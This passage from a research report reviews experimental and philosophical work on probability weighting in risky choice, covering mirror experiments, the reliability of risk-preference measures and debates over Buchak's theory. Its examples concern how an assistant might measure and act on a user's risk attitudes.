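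Participants randomly assigned to see five different probabilities showed the usual distortion, while those assigned to see 21 weighted probabilities almost linearly. The difference appeared both online and in the laboratory, and it remained when the researchers fitted only the 25 lotteries that both groups saw. The curvature of u and the consistency of people's choices did not differ detectably between the groups, so this is a rare case of a change in w alone. The groups started out alike and had clearly separated by about the 85th choice. The experiment cannot show what happens to rare outcomes, since no probability was below 20%, and the fitted w had only one parameter. Still, the measured curve depended on how many probabilities the experimenter used.

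One theory of why w might depend on recent experience comes from neuroscience. According to the principle of efficient coding, the brain registers quantities with some noise and registers most precisely the ones it expects to meet most often. The best guess about a noisy quantity lies somewhere between the signal and what is typical. In a simple version,

perceived probability = λp + (1 − λ)d

where d is the typical probability and λ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the signal. If d = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, a person perceives a 10% chance as 20% and a 90% chance as 80%. An experimenter would record inverse-S weighting, even though she is trying to weight the chances correctly.

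Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested the principle for both parts of RDU, u and w. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (2022), they varied how often different payoffs appeared. People's choices responded more to the payoffs they had seen more often, and people took more risk when large payoffs were common. An analyst would read that as a change in u. In a later experiment, they varied how often different probabilities appeared, and people's valuations responded more to the more frequent ones, which changes w.

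The experiment with the two lists does not fit the simplest version of this theory. Each of the five shared probabilities came up 42 times for participants who saw few probabilities and ten times for the others. The first group should have perceived them more accurately, but it distorted them more. In both lines of research, w can change within an hour, but the proposed causes differ.

### Cognitive uncertainty

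The same formula works if λ stands for how sure people are of their answer rather than how clearly they perceive a number. Someone who has no clear idea what a lottery is worth to her may settle on an amount near the middle and adjust it only a little as the probability changes. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber use the term cognitive uncertainty for a person's doubt about which decision is best given her own preferences. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), they had people value lotteries and say how sure they were of their valuations. The valuations of less certain people varied less with the probability of winning, so their curves were flatter in the middle. Making the problems harder also flattened the curves. This second result matters more, because people who are unsure may differ from others in many ways, whereas the experimenters controlled the difficulty.

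Researchers disagree about what people mean when they say they are unsure. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked participants why they were less than fully confident in their choices between lotteries. For half of the choices, a top-rated reason was that they could not know what they would receive. Reasons implying that they might have decided badly were top-rated for only 22% of choices. This suggests that many people were reporting the risk in the lottery, which even someone with perfectly clear preferences would notice.

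In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the survey with 206 people and found almost the same share, 49%. They then asked what those participants had meant. In 74% of cases, participants said that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which option they preferred, and in the rest, they said they just didn't know how much they would get. This supports Enke and Graeber's interpretation, although participants chose between two ready-made explanations after the fact.

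In Bernheim and colleagues' data, low confidence went with stronger responses to changes in the amounts and probabilities of real lotteries. This less noticed result is harder to reconcile with the theory, which predicts weaker responses. Weaker responses appeared only in tasks without risk. However, the data come from choices between options, while the evidence that uncertainty flattens w comes mainly from valuations.

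Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 problems from a large data set in which people faced each choice five times in a row. People contradicted themselves more often when a lottery's payoffs were more spread out, and more often at intermediate probabilities than at extreme ones. The error rules described earlier usually assume that a person's noise level is the same for every question. If it varies with the probability, a fit that ignores this may attribute part of the variation to w.

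### Random answers

Careless answers can be mistaken for a risk attitude. When people state valuations, carelessness produces a spurious inverse-S curve, which van de Kuilen and Wakker suspected had happened in some studies. Suppose someone values every lottery at its average payoff but answers one question in five by picking an amount between $0 and $25 at random. Her average valuation of a 10% chance of $25 will be $4.50 instead of $2.50, and that of a 90% chance will be $20.50 instead of $22.50. If u is a straight line, this gives w(0.1) = 0.18 and w(0.9) = 0.82. Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curve has nearly the same value at 0.1, 0.19, but a much lower one at 0.9, 0.71.

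In a series of choices, random answers pull the results towards an even split between the safer and riskier options. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, give an example of ten choices, in seven of which the riskier option has the higher average payoff. Someone who cares only about average payoffs picks the safer option three times, while someone who chooses at random picks it about five times and so looks risk-averse. Their meta-analysis of 62 results from 30 studies found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. Studies that had reported a link tended to use tasks in which errors look like risk aversion or risk seeking.

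Repeating some questions would show how inconsistent a person's answers are, but it would not reveal a shortcut that she uses every time. To detect such a shortcut, an experimenter needs a question with a known right answer.

### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, created such questions by removing the risk. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the lottery's "deterministic mirror", they received the average contents of all 100 boxes, $22.50 in this example, for certain. Valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 loses money, whatever a person's u and w.

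In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online used price lists to value a set of lotteries and their mirrors, in random order. They overvalued the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 and undervalued the mirror of a 90% chance, as they did with the lotteries. Across the gains and losses in the fourfold pattern, the distortion was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of people showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

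Further versions of the experiment brought the total to 673 participants. Using four boxes instead of 100, which makes the arithmetic easy, changed little. In a version with five times as much money at stake, 113 students still showed both patterns in the mirrors, but the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong as in the lotteries and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Another 100 people named a price instead of filling in a list. This changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it changed them in nearly the same way for lotteries and mirrors.

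Oprea concludes that these patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing something presented in pieces. He argues that such valuations don't reliably reveal people's attitudes to risk, though people may still have them. If he is right, most of the curves in this report that are based on certainty equivalents describe how people simplify a valuation task.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the result to confusion. Before each half of the experiment, participants answered four questions about how it would pay, and 75% of them made at least one mistake. Mistakes were much more common for the mirrors than for the lotteries. Among the 25% who made none, the median participant valued the mirrors at their true worth and still showed the fourfold pattern in the lotteries. Uri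 Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance of the same amount, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who answered every question correctly, the figure was 12.4%.

Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer mistakes as they went. He also shows that the result depends on using the median. Among people with perfect scores, mean valuations of the mirrors were still distorted in the usual direction, and about three-quarters of all departures from the true value went that way. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained.

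The median shows that a typical person who understood the instructions could value a mirror correctly and still weighted the probabilities in the lottery. The mean shows that the remaining mistakes were lopsided, but random mistakes about extreme probabilities would be lopsided too, because the scale has fixed ends. Carelessness could also explain the correlation between the two tasks, since a careless person is likely to be careless in both. The reply therefore successfully defends the claim that people make systematic-looking mistakes even without risk, but it gives much less support to the claim that the same mistakes account for most of the weighting in lotteries.

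Bernheim and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 4,000 participants in total. People chose between a chance of winning $30 and a sure amount that was a dollar more or a dollar less than the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time. In the riskless versions, both options paid a fixed amount, but people had to calculate at least one of the amounts. In some conditions, participants filled in a table of what each option could pay, either before or after choosing. A separate experiment with 1,200 people used the same display for risky and riskless tasks, as Oprea had, and sometimes added a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk.

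| Condition | Chose the sure amount, real lotteries | Chose the "sure" amount, riskless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Table filled in after choosing | 76% | 64% |
| Table filled in before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, no quiz mistakes | 81% | 49% |

The better people understood that there was no risk, the closer their riskless choices came to an even split, while their caution about real lotteries hardly changed. The common ratio effect, the Allais pattern in which people take the safer option less often once both chances shrink, changed similarly. Among participants with no quiz mistakes, the drop was 16 percentage points for real lotteries and zero for riskless versions. The tables show that the two kinds of task had looked alike because some people mistook riskless options for risky ones. People who filled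 in the table before choosing described at least one option as risky in 12% of the riskless tasks. They took the "sure" amount 71% of the time in those tasks, against 53% in the other riskless tasks.

People who failed the quiz showed the usual patterns slightly less strongly in real lotteries than people who passed. This is evidence against Oprea's suggestion that those who fail are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere, because they should then have shown the patterns more strongly in the lotteries as well. People also reported working differently in the two tasks. In one experiment, 82% said they had made calculations for the riskless versions and 48% for the lotteries.

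The evidence therefore still supports treating caution about likely gains and the common ratio effect as responses to risk. The evidence for extra weight on small chances of the best outcome is weaker, because it comes most clearly from the high prices people put on long shots, and random answers also raise those prices. George Wu's experiment, which Data Colada describes, avoided prices by having people choose between a gamble and a sure amount. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries and not with mirrors, but only about half took the gamble when the chance was 10%. Oprea cites a different experiment, by Ferdinand Vieider, in which choices between mirrors were almost identical to choices between lotteries. A taste for long shots does appear in simple choices at much smaller probabilities. In a hypothetical question from Kahneman and Tversky in 1979,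 72% of people chose a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 over a sure 5.

Mirrors may be more useful for checking an individual's answers than for settling this dispute. Suppose a user values a 10% chance of $25 at $6, which implies a weight of 0.24 with a straight-line u. If she also values a guaranteed payment of 10% of $25 at $6, an assistant has no reason to treat the 0.24 as her attitude to risk. The check works only if she understood that the second payment is guaranteed, so the assistant would first have to ask her whether she did.

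## Stability over time, across tests and outside the laboratory

An AI assistant would probably measure a person's weighting once and then act on it for months, in decisions very different from the test questions. If she took the test again six months later, her curve might look different, either because she had changed or because the first measurement was poor. Even if the curve stayed the same, it might be a poor predictor of how she invests, insures herself or looks after her health.

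### Noise and real change

Most of the evidence on stability comes from panels, which put the same questions to the same people at intervals. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, collected 358 measures of risk preference from 33 panels, which they divided by country into 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents in all. They sorted the measures into three kinds:

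- Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in an area such as health.
- Frequency measures ask how often people do risky things, such as smoking or drinking.
- Behavioural measures are tasks, usually choices between gambles.

A low correlation between two rounds of a panel can mean that people changed or that the measure is noisy. To tell these apart, Bagaïni and colleagues used a formula for how the correlation depends on the number of years, t, between the rounds:

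correlation after t years = rel × [1 + change × (stab^t − 1)]

Here "rel" is the reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. "Change" is the share of those reliable differences that can shift over time, and "stab" is how strongly that changeable share persists from one year to the next. Random error lowers the correlation by the same factor at every interval, whereas real change lowers it more over longer intervals. The curve therefore starts lower when there is more error and falls more steeply when people change more.

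Suppose rel is 0.6, change is 0.5 and stab is 0.8. The correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, and it never falls below 0.30. A measure with a reliability of 0.25 and no real change would give a correlation of 0.25 at every interval. The people would be perfectly stable, and the measure would still rank them badly. (A mood that passes within days counts as error in this model.)

The average reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Frequency measures varied most, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical acts. Among the behavioural measures, investment tasks were the most reliable, at 0.33, and insurance tasks the least, at 0.21. Behavioural measures were even less reliable than people's reports of their emotions, which one would expect to fluctuate.

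These figures do not test w. A typical behavioural measure reduces a person's answers to one number, such as the share of risky choices she made or how often she pumped a simulated balloon that might burst. That number mixes u, w and carelessness, so people with very different weighting curves can get the same score. The parameters behind the score could be more or less stable than the score itself.

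### Agreement between measures

In the same panels, the average correlation between measures was 0.17. Propensity measures correlated with each other at 0.41, and behavioural measures at 0.20. Correlations between different kinds of measure were lower, at 0.15 for propensity and behavioural measures, 0.06 for propensity and frequency measures, and 0.02 for frequency and behavioural measures.

Measurement noise by itself lowers such correlations. If the errors in two measures are independent, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise. For two behavioural measures this gives 0.20/0.25, or 0.80, so the panels' tasks might be measuring nearly the same thing with a lot of noise. For propensity and frequency measures the corrected figure is 0.10, so noise cannot explain why people's stated willingness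 to take risks is so weakly related to how often they say they take them. Part of the reason is that many of these pairs compare different areas of life, such as willingness to take social risks and smoking. Agreement was higher when both measures covered the same area.

Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main reason measures disagree, because pairs of more reliable measures did not agree much better. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs agreed. But this does not show how much noise lowers agreement overall.

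A large laboratory study supports their view. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin complete 39 measures in a day, and 109 of them repeated the session six months later. The behavioural measures had an average retest correlation of 0.46, well above the panels' 0.25, but they correlated at only 0.08 with each other, or about 0.17 after the same correction. The tasks were more varied than those in the panels, and included card games and a traffic simulation as well as lotteries. Frey and colleagues warn that the correction can exaggerate correlations when reliabilities are low, which applies even more strongly to the 0.80 above. Noise may explain much of the disagreement between similar gambling tasks, but tasks that look different seem to measure different things.

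Fitting a theory to each task does not obviously improve agreement between tasks. Fitted parameters also agreed poorly across tasks in Zhou and Hey's work and in earlier work that Bagaïni and colleagues cite.

### Retests of fitted weighting curves

A few studies have fitted u and w to the same people twice. Lau, Yoo and Zhao (2023), in *Temporal stability of cumulative prospect theory*, distinguish two kinds of stability such studies can test for. Stability at the population level means that the distribution of parameters stays the same. Stability at the individual level means that people with a high value the first time also have a high value the second time. Population stability does not imply individual stability, because people can exchange values without changing the distribution.

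The clearest figures on the stability of w over time come from Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*. They had 144 students in Maastricht value 20 lotteries using price lists, and 53 returned for a second session five to ten weeks later. For w they used Prelec's formula with β fixed at 1, so that α alone determines the curve. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.73 for α and 0.77 for the exponent of u. The correlations for single certainty equivalents were lower, between 0.36 and 0.68, so combining many answers made the measurements more reliable.

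The 0.73 is far better than the 0.25 of the panels' tasks, but two features of the design limit what it shows about w. The students saw the same lists both times, and someone who always switches near the middle of a list will look stable whatever her attitude to risk. Fixing β also fixes the height of the curve, which is where Richard found most of the differences between people. The 0.73 is therefore little evidence about whether a user's optimism or pessimism is stable, which would be useful for an assistant.

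A correlation of 0.73 also allows large changes in individual estimates. The average α of the returning students fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.37, but the spread of the estimates implies that individual students' changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 (treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one). If a user's estimated α is 0.41 in March, it could easily be 0.23 or 0.59 by May, and about one user in three would change by more than that.

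| Estimate of α | Weight of a 5% chance of the worst outcome | Most she would pay to avoid a 5% chance of losing $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.40 | $79 |
| 0.41 | 0.26 | $51 |
| 0.59 | 0.16 | $32 |

The last column assumes RDU with a linear u. If avoiding a night in the airport is worth the $200 to her, an assistant that relies in May on a March measurement of her weighting might buy her a $45 upgrade she no longer wants, or turn down a $70 one she would now want.

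Glöckner and Pachur (2012) fitted CPT to people's choices in two sessions a week apart. Every parameter correlated across the sessions, and the correlations were stronger with a simpler version of the theory. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2013) describes the correlations as moderate. CPT also predicted people's choices better with each person's own parameters than with the same parameters for everyone, so the individual estimates were informative.

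Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, reanalysed these data, which came from 64 people who each made 138 choices per session. For gains, the group's average parameters gave almost the same weighting curve in both weeks. They imply that a 50% chance had a weight of 0.49 in the first week and 0.47 in the second, while a 5% chance had a weight of 0.11 in the first and 0.12 in the second.

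The study's main question was whether hierarchical models, which pull each person's estimate towards the group, make individual estimates more stable. These models brought a person's two estimates closer together, but the correlations between sessions did not generally improve, and predictions of people's later choices were about as accurate as without them. For one parameter of Birnbaum's model, which describes how consistently people choose, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.29. A few people had unusually high values in both sessions, and the hierarchical model had treated these values as probable errors. If an assistant used such a model, its estimate of a user would change less from month to month, partly because the model would treat real differences between her and the group as noise.

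Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer (2012), in *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences*, retested 86 people after a month. The group's parameters were very stable, but a third of the individuals, nearly thirty people, changed significantly. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the other two-thirds may also have changed, since noisy answers make real changes hard to detect. Zeisberger and colleagues also point out that very different combinations of parameters can describe nearly the same preferences, so a user's estimated w may change only because the second fit divides those preferences differently between u and w.

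Group averages are consistent in other studies too. Baucells and Villasís (2010), in *Stability of risk preferences and the reflection effect of prospect theory*, found that the overall pattern of choices was very similar in two sessions. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, and the averages fit the usual flattening u and inverse-S w.

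People who come back for a second session may differ from those who don't, which can make a group look more or less stable than it is. Wölbert and Riedl found no significant difference between the two groups in their data. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2019), in *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, corrected for this in a Danish experiment by randomly varying the incentives to take part, and in general still found stable risk preferences.

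### What low reliability costs

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k repeats of a measure whose own reliability is r:

reliability of k repeats = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, twelve repeats give a reliability of 3/3.75, or 0.8. The table shows how many repeats other measures would need to reach 0.8. It also shows how often a single use would put two randomly chosen people in the right order, if scores and errors follow a normal distribution. Guessing would be right half the time. For the laboratory studies, the table uses the retest correlation as the reliability.

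| Measure | Reliability | Two people in the right order | Repeats needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tasks in panels | 0.25 | 67% | 12 |
| Behavioural tasks, Frey and colleagues | 0.46 | 74% | 5 |
| Self-reported willingness in panels | 0.61 | 79% | 3 |
| Prelec's α, Wölbert and Riedl | 0.73 | 83% | 2 |

The effect of low reliability on a single user's score is easiest to see at the extremes. Suppose a user scores as more cautious than 98% of people on a task with a reliability of 0.25. The best estimate of her true score is only a quarter as far from the average as her measured score, and there is about a one in eight chance that she is less cautious than average. With a reliability of 0.8, that chance is negligible.

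The formula assumes that the repeats are parallel, meaning that they all measure the same thing equally well and their errors are unrelated. Repeating a task soon afterwards breaks this assumption if the user remembers her answers or takes the same shortcut each time, because the twelve repeats would then agree partly through shared errors. Using twelve different tasks would also break it, since different tasks partly measure different things. Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one factor, and its retest correlation was not much higher than those of the individual tasks.

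Wölbert and Riedl's data offer a partial check on how much asking more questions would help. When they split the 20 lotteries into two halves and estimated α from each, the two estimates correlated at 0.78 in the first session and 0.83 in the second. By the formula, the full set has a reliability of about 0.9 within a session. Noise alone would then lower the correlation between sessions to about 0.9, so the further drop to 0.73 must come from something that differed between the two days. Asking more questions on one day would not remove that drop, so an assistant would do better to spread its questions over several weeks, which would also show whether the user's answers were drifting.

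### Self-reports and self-image

In both the panels and Frey and colleagues' study, asking people how willing they are to take risks gave more stable results than watching them choose. Frey and colleagues also looked for a general factor of risk preference, comparable to the general factor of intelligence. Their model splits each measure into a part shared with all the others, a part shared with a few similar ones, and a remainder. The general factor had a retest correlation of 0.85 over six months, higher than all but one of the other measures and factors.

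The factor is narrower than its name suggests. It accounted for about a fifth of all the variation in the 39 measures, but almost none of the variation in the behavioural ones. Thirty of the measures were self-reports of attitudes or conduct, so the factor was bound to strongly reflect whatever self-reports have in common. When Frey and colleagues kept only the measures that fitted the model best, no behavioural measure remained.

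One objection is that self-reports are stable because people's self-images are stable. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous will say so in January and again in July, whatever she does in between. Her answers to similar questions asked one after another would also agree, because she would describe herself the same way each time.

Frey and colleagues reply that self-reports also agree with evidence other than people's own answers. In research on impulsivity, a related trait, self-descriptions correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who know the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. Self-reported impulsivity and self-control also predict drug use, teenage pregnancy and financial security better than tasks do. For risk itself, the best-known evidence comes from Dohmen and colleagues (2011), who studied a large German household survey that asks people to rate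 their readiness to take risks from 0 to 10. Wölbert and Riedl report that the answers were related to whether people held stocks, were self-employed, played sports or smoked.

The reply shows that self-reports reflect more than self-flattery. In many studies, however, people also report their own behaviour, so their self-image could influence both answers. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies test how well risk measures predict behaviour, and they call for tests against records such as hospital visits and share portfolios.

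Even a valid self-report does not yield a weighting function, because a rating of 7 out of 10 has no units that the RDU formula could use. Such a rating is easy to give to an AI as an instruction, which a later section examines. Self-reports also predict w only weakly. In Wölbert and Riedl's data, students who said they were more willing to take risks in general had a straighter u and a straighter w, but the correlations were about 0.3, which leaves about 90% of the variation in α unexplained.

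### Predicting conduct outside the laboratory

Wölbert and Riedl's estimates of u and w were related to how much risk students said they took with investments and in trusting strangers, but not to how much they said they took in driving, sport or health. *The Relevance of Subjective Benefits in Risky Choice Across ten Domains* reports a similar result from a retest study with 226 participants. Their risk-taking in everyday scenarios was very stable within each area of life but mostly unrelated to their prospect theory parameters.

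Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that such failures come partly from measuring the wrong aspect of risk. They had 658 German pupils, aged 10 to 21, choose between sure amounts and 50-50 gambles, and asked them about eleven kinds of behaviour, from saving to excessive smartphone use. They measured prudence as well as risk aversion. A prudent person who has to bear an extra risk would rather bear it when she is well off than badly off. Her utility function u flattens quickly at first and then more slowly.

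Their simple measure of risk aversion was unrelated to health behaviour and to financial decisions. But more prudent pupils behaved more healthily, a link that measuring risk aversion alone would have missed. In the full model, a pupil one standard deviation above average in prudence was 0.16 standard deviations below average in smartphone addiction.

The general survey question about willingness to take risks was related to six of the eleven behaviours, and the simple measure of risk aversion to four. Some of these relations were weak, and at the 10% significance threshold that Schneider and Sutter used, chance alone would produce about one for each measure. The survey answers correlated as strongly with a simple measure of prudence as with risk aversion, so Schneider and Sutter conclude that the question predicts more because it captures several attitudes at once. This also makes the answers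 harder to act on. Pupils who called themselves more willing to take risks did more to avoid same-day mishaps, such as going hungry on a journey, and were slightly more likely to have insurance. Some economic models predict this for less prudent people, but an assistant that read the answer simply as appetite for risk would have predicted the opposite.

The behaviour in this study was self-reported. The experiment also provides little evidence about w, because Schneider and Sutter used even gambles and calculated u from them under expected utility. They report that their main results hold when they allow for weighting, but they did not test whether weighting itself predicts behaviour.

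Insurance looks like a better place to observe w outside the laboratory, since people spend their own money on it to protect against unlikely losses. If a driver has a 5% chance of an accident, lowering her deductible (the part of the damage she must cover herself) from $1,000 to $500 saves her $25 on average. With a straight-line u, she would pay up to $49 for the lower deductible if w(p) = p², and up to about $103 with Tversky and Kahneman's curve. These stakes are too small for the curvature of u over wealth to matter much, so a payment well above $25 seems to reveal weighting.

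It does so only if she knows that her chance of an accident is 5%. If she pays $60, she may be giving a 5% chance a weight of 0.12, or she may think the chance is 12% and weight it correctly. She chooses the same policy in both cases, but the difference matters to an assistant, because telling her the accident rate could correct a mistaken belief but would not change a weighting. What she pays for one policy may also be a poor predictor of what she would pay for another. Wölbert and Riedl cite field studies in which many people were not comparably risk-averse in their health, disability and car insurance.

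## Whether risk weightings are values to respect or errors to correct

An assistant with an accurate measurement of w must still decide whether to respect it or correct it. Suppose a driver gives a 5% chance of an accident a weight of 10%. The assistant should buy her the lower deductible if the extra weight reflects what she wants, but would waste her money by doing so if the weight is an error, like a wrong belief about the accident rate. Philosophers have argued over whether such weights are values or errors, and economists have tested whether people keep the resulting choices when they can reconsider them.

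### Buchak's defence

In expected utility theory, what a person should do depends on how much she values each possible outcome and how likely she thinks each action is to produce it. Buchak argues that these two judgements are not enough. Two people can agree on every utility and probability and still disagree about whether to take something they want moderately and are sure to get, or a chance at something they want much more. Buchak sees this as a third judgement, about how to pursue one's goals as a whole, which w represents. Under expected utility theory, everyone has to make this judgement the same way, by caring only about average utility.

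Buchak imagines how a man named Maurice might explain the usual choices in the Allais problems. In one problem, he takes the certain $1 million because it raises the minimum he can get. In the other, he could end up with nothing whichever lottery he picks, so he tries for the $5 million. Maurice is comparing the worst outcome of each lottery, which is a property of the lottery as a whole, and he has not misunderstood the probabilities.

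*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two general kinds of argument for expected utility theory. One kind derives the theory from axioms, conditions that any rational set of preferences supposedly meets. The other holds that people who follow the theory do better in the long run. The long-run argument is convincing for someone who decides every week whether to insure a parcel, because her gains and losses will average out. It is much weaker for a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, because she will do so only once. The popularity of the Allais choices does not show that they are rational. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that people's departures from the standard theory may be irrelevant to what they ought to do.

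Buchak argues that giving the worst outcome extra weight is permissible for someone who cares about that outcome in this way. Her argument does not justify a weight that comes from misreading the question, or from starting at the prize and adjusting too little. Experiments on framing and complexity suggest that many measured weights come partly from such errors.

### Choices made in stages

The main objection to Buchak's theory is that people who follow it can abandon their own plans. Suppose a woman with a linear utility function u and a risk weighting function w(p) = p² has a 75% chance of winning 100. If she doesn't win, she can choose between a sure 30 and an 80% chance of 45.

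| When she compares them | Sure 30 | 80% chance of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Before she knows whether she has won the 100 | 30 + 0.5625 × 70 = 69.375 | 0.9025 × 45 + 0.5625 × 55 = 71.55 |
| After she has missed the 100 | 30 | 0.64 × 45 = 28.8 |

Beforehand she plans to gamble, but when the time comes she prefers the sure 30. She has learned nothing new about the two options, but their place in the ranking has changed. Beforehand, missing the 100 has a total decision weight of 0.4375. Winning the 45 accounts for 0.34, or 78% of that total. Once she has missed the 100, winning the 45 has a weight of only 64%. Under expected utility its share is 80% at both times, so the plan and the later choice always agree.

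The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that such preferences can lead people to choose strategies that leave them worse off whatever happens. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options give the same result when some event occurs, a person should compare them only by their results when the event does not occur. Here both plans pay 100 if she wins, so the 100 should not affect the comparison.

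Suppose she starts with the right to the sure 30 if she misses the 100. A trader offers to replace it with the gamble for a fee of 1, and she accepts because 70.55 is more than 69.375. If she misses the 100, the trader offers to change the gamble back into a sure 30 for another 1, and she accepts again. She ends up with 99 or 28. If she had refused both trades, she would have had 100 or 30.

She would refuse the trader's first offer if she foresaw the second. Decision theorists call someone who plans around her own later choices sophisticated. But because she knows she will take the sure 30, the whole situation is worth 69.375 to her, and she would pay up to about 2.2 to have that option removed in advance. She would also rather commit to the gamble now than wait and find out for free whether she has won the 100. It seems odd that a good way of pursuing one's goals would make extra options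 and free information unwelcome.

Buchak accepts that it can be rational for such a person to refuse free information. In her 2013 book she defends sophisticated choice and denies that preferences are irrational because they change over time. Before the draw the woman is choosing between lotteries that will probably give her 100, and afterwards between lotteries that cannot. Someone who cares about the lottery as a whole has a reason to treat these choices differently. This is a fair defence of each preference taken separately, but it does less to answer Briggs's complaint about how the two work together.

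She could also stick to her plan and gamble after missing the 100, which philosophers call resolute choice. People find this hard because by then they would rather have the 30. An assistant could do it easily, but its user might object when she saw it gamble with money she now wanted to keep safe. The next section describes training methods that deal with this inconsistency.

### Lotteries within a whole life

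In *Risk Writ Large* (2017), Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that Buchak's theory gets its appeal from isolated lotteries, but its formula is meant to cover everything a person cares about. Someone who wins $1 million could still have a good or bad life, so the win is not a final outcome. They show that the theory may no longer produce the Allais choices if one counts this uncertainty.

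Uncertainty about the rest of a person's life can remove the Allais pattern. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and let w(p) = p². If nothing else is uncertain, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble with a 1% risk of nothing is worth 0.990, so a person with these preferences takes the million. Now suppose that the rest of her life adds or subtracts a normally distributed amount of utility with a standard deviation of 0.25. The million no longer guarantees her a particular outcome, and its value falls to 0.859, while the gamble is worth 0.877. She now gambles, and she still tries for the $5 million in the other Allais problem, so the pattern disappears. A more pessimistic weighting does not bring it back in this example, because with w(p) = p⁵ she plays safe in both problems.

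A defender can reply that people are entitled to consider a choice on its own and to treat the million as final. Experimenters make the same assumption when they measure w from separate lotteries. But an assistant would then need a rule for what counts as a single decision. Using the same w, it could make opposite recommendations about an investment depending on whether it evaluated the investment alone or as part of the user's overall finances, and it could not tell from her answers to lottery questions which recommendation was right.

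### When people can reconsider

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed an influential version of expected utility theory, made the Allais choices when he first saw the problems. On reflection he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people would do the same, an assistant would have good reason to disregard their weighting.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people regard their violations of choice axioms as mistakes. The 110 participants, mostly students, were in Ohio. They first saw six axioms written as rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. They could let each rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and either decision could determine their payment. About 85% handed the choice to the rule. Participants then chose between lotteries for which people often violate the rules. Finally,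 they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Probability weighting conflicts mainly with the independence axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the reverse of each axiom, to test whether people agree with any rule they see. Nobody defends reversed independence, under which combining two lotteries with the same third one flips the preference between them instead of leaving it unchanged. The researchers later repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. The table shows what participants did about the conflicts, excluding the few who made other changes.

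| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed their choices to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Stochastic dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Across all six axioms, people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices usually changed their choices to fit the axiom. They did this most readily for simple axioms, such as making the same choice when the same question comes up twice. For independence, the evidence that they were correcting mistakes is much weaker. Online participants changed their choices to fit a reversed version of the axiom as often as to fit the real one, so many may have been following whatever rule was on the screen.

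The low rate of change also doesn't show that people rejected independence after thinking it over. They restored stochastic dominance even less often, although 90% had adopted it and hardly anyone defends violating it. Both axioms involve combining lotteries, and participants may not have understood the conflict. Some were also tired, since they left more conflicts unresolved towards the end.

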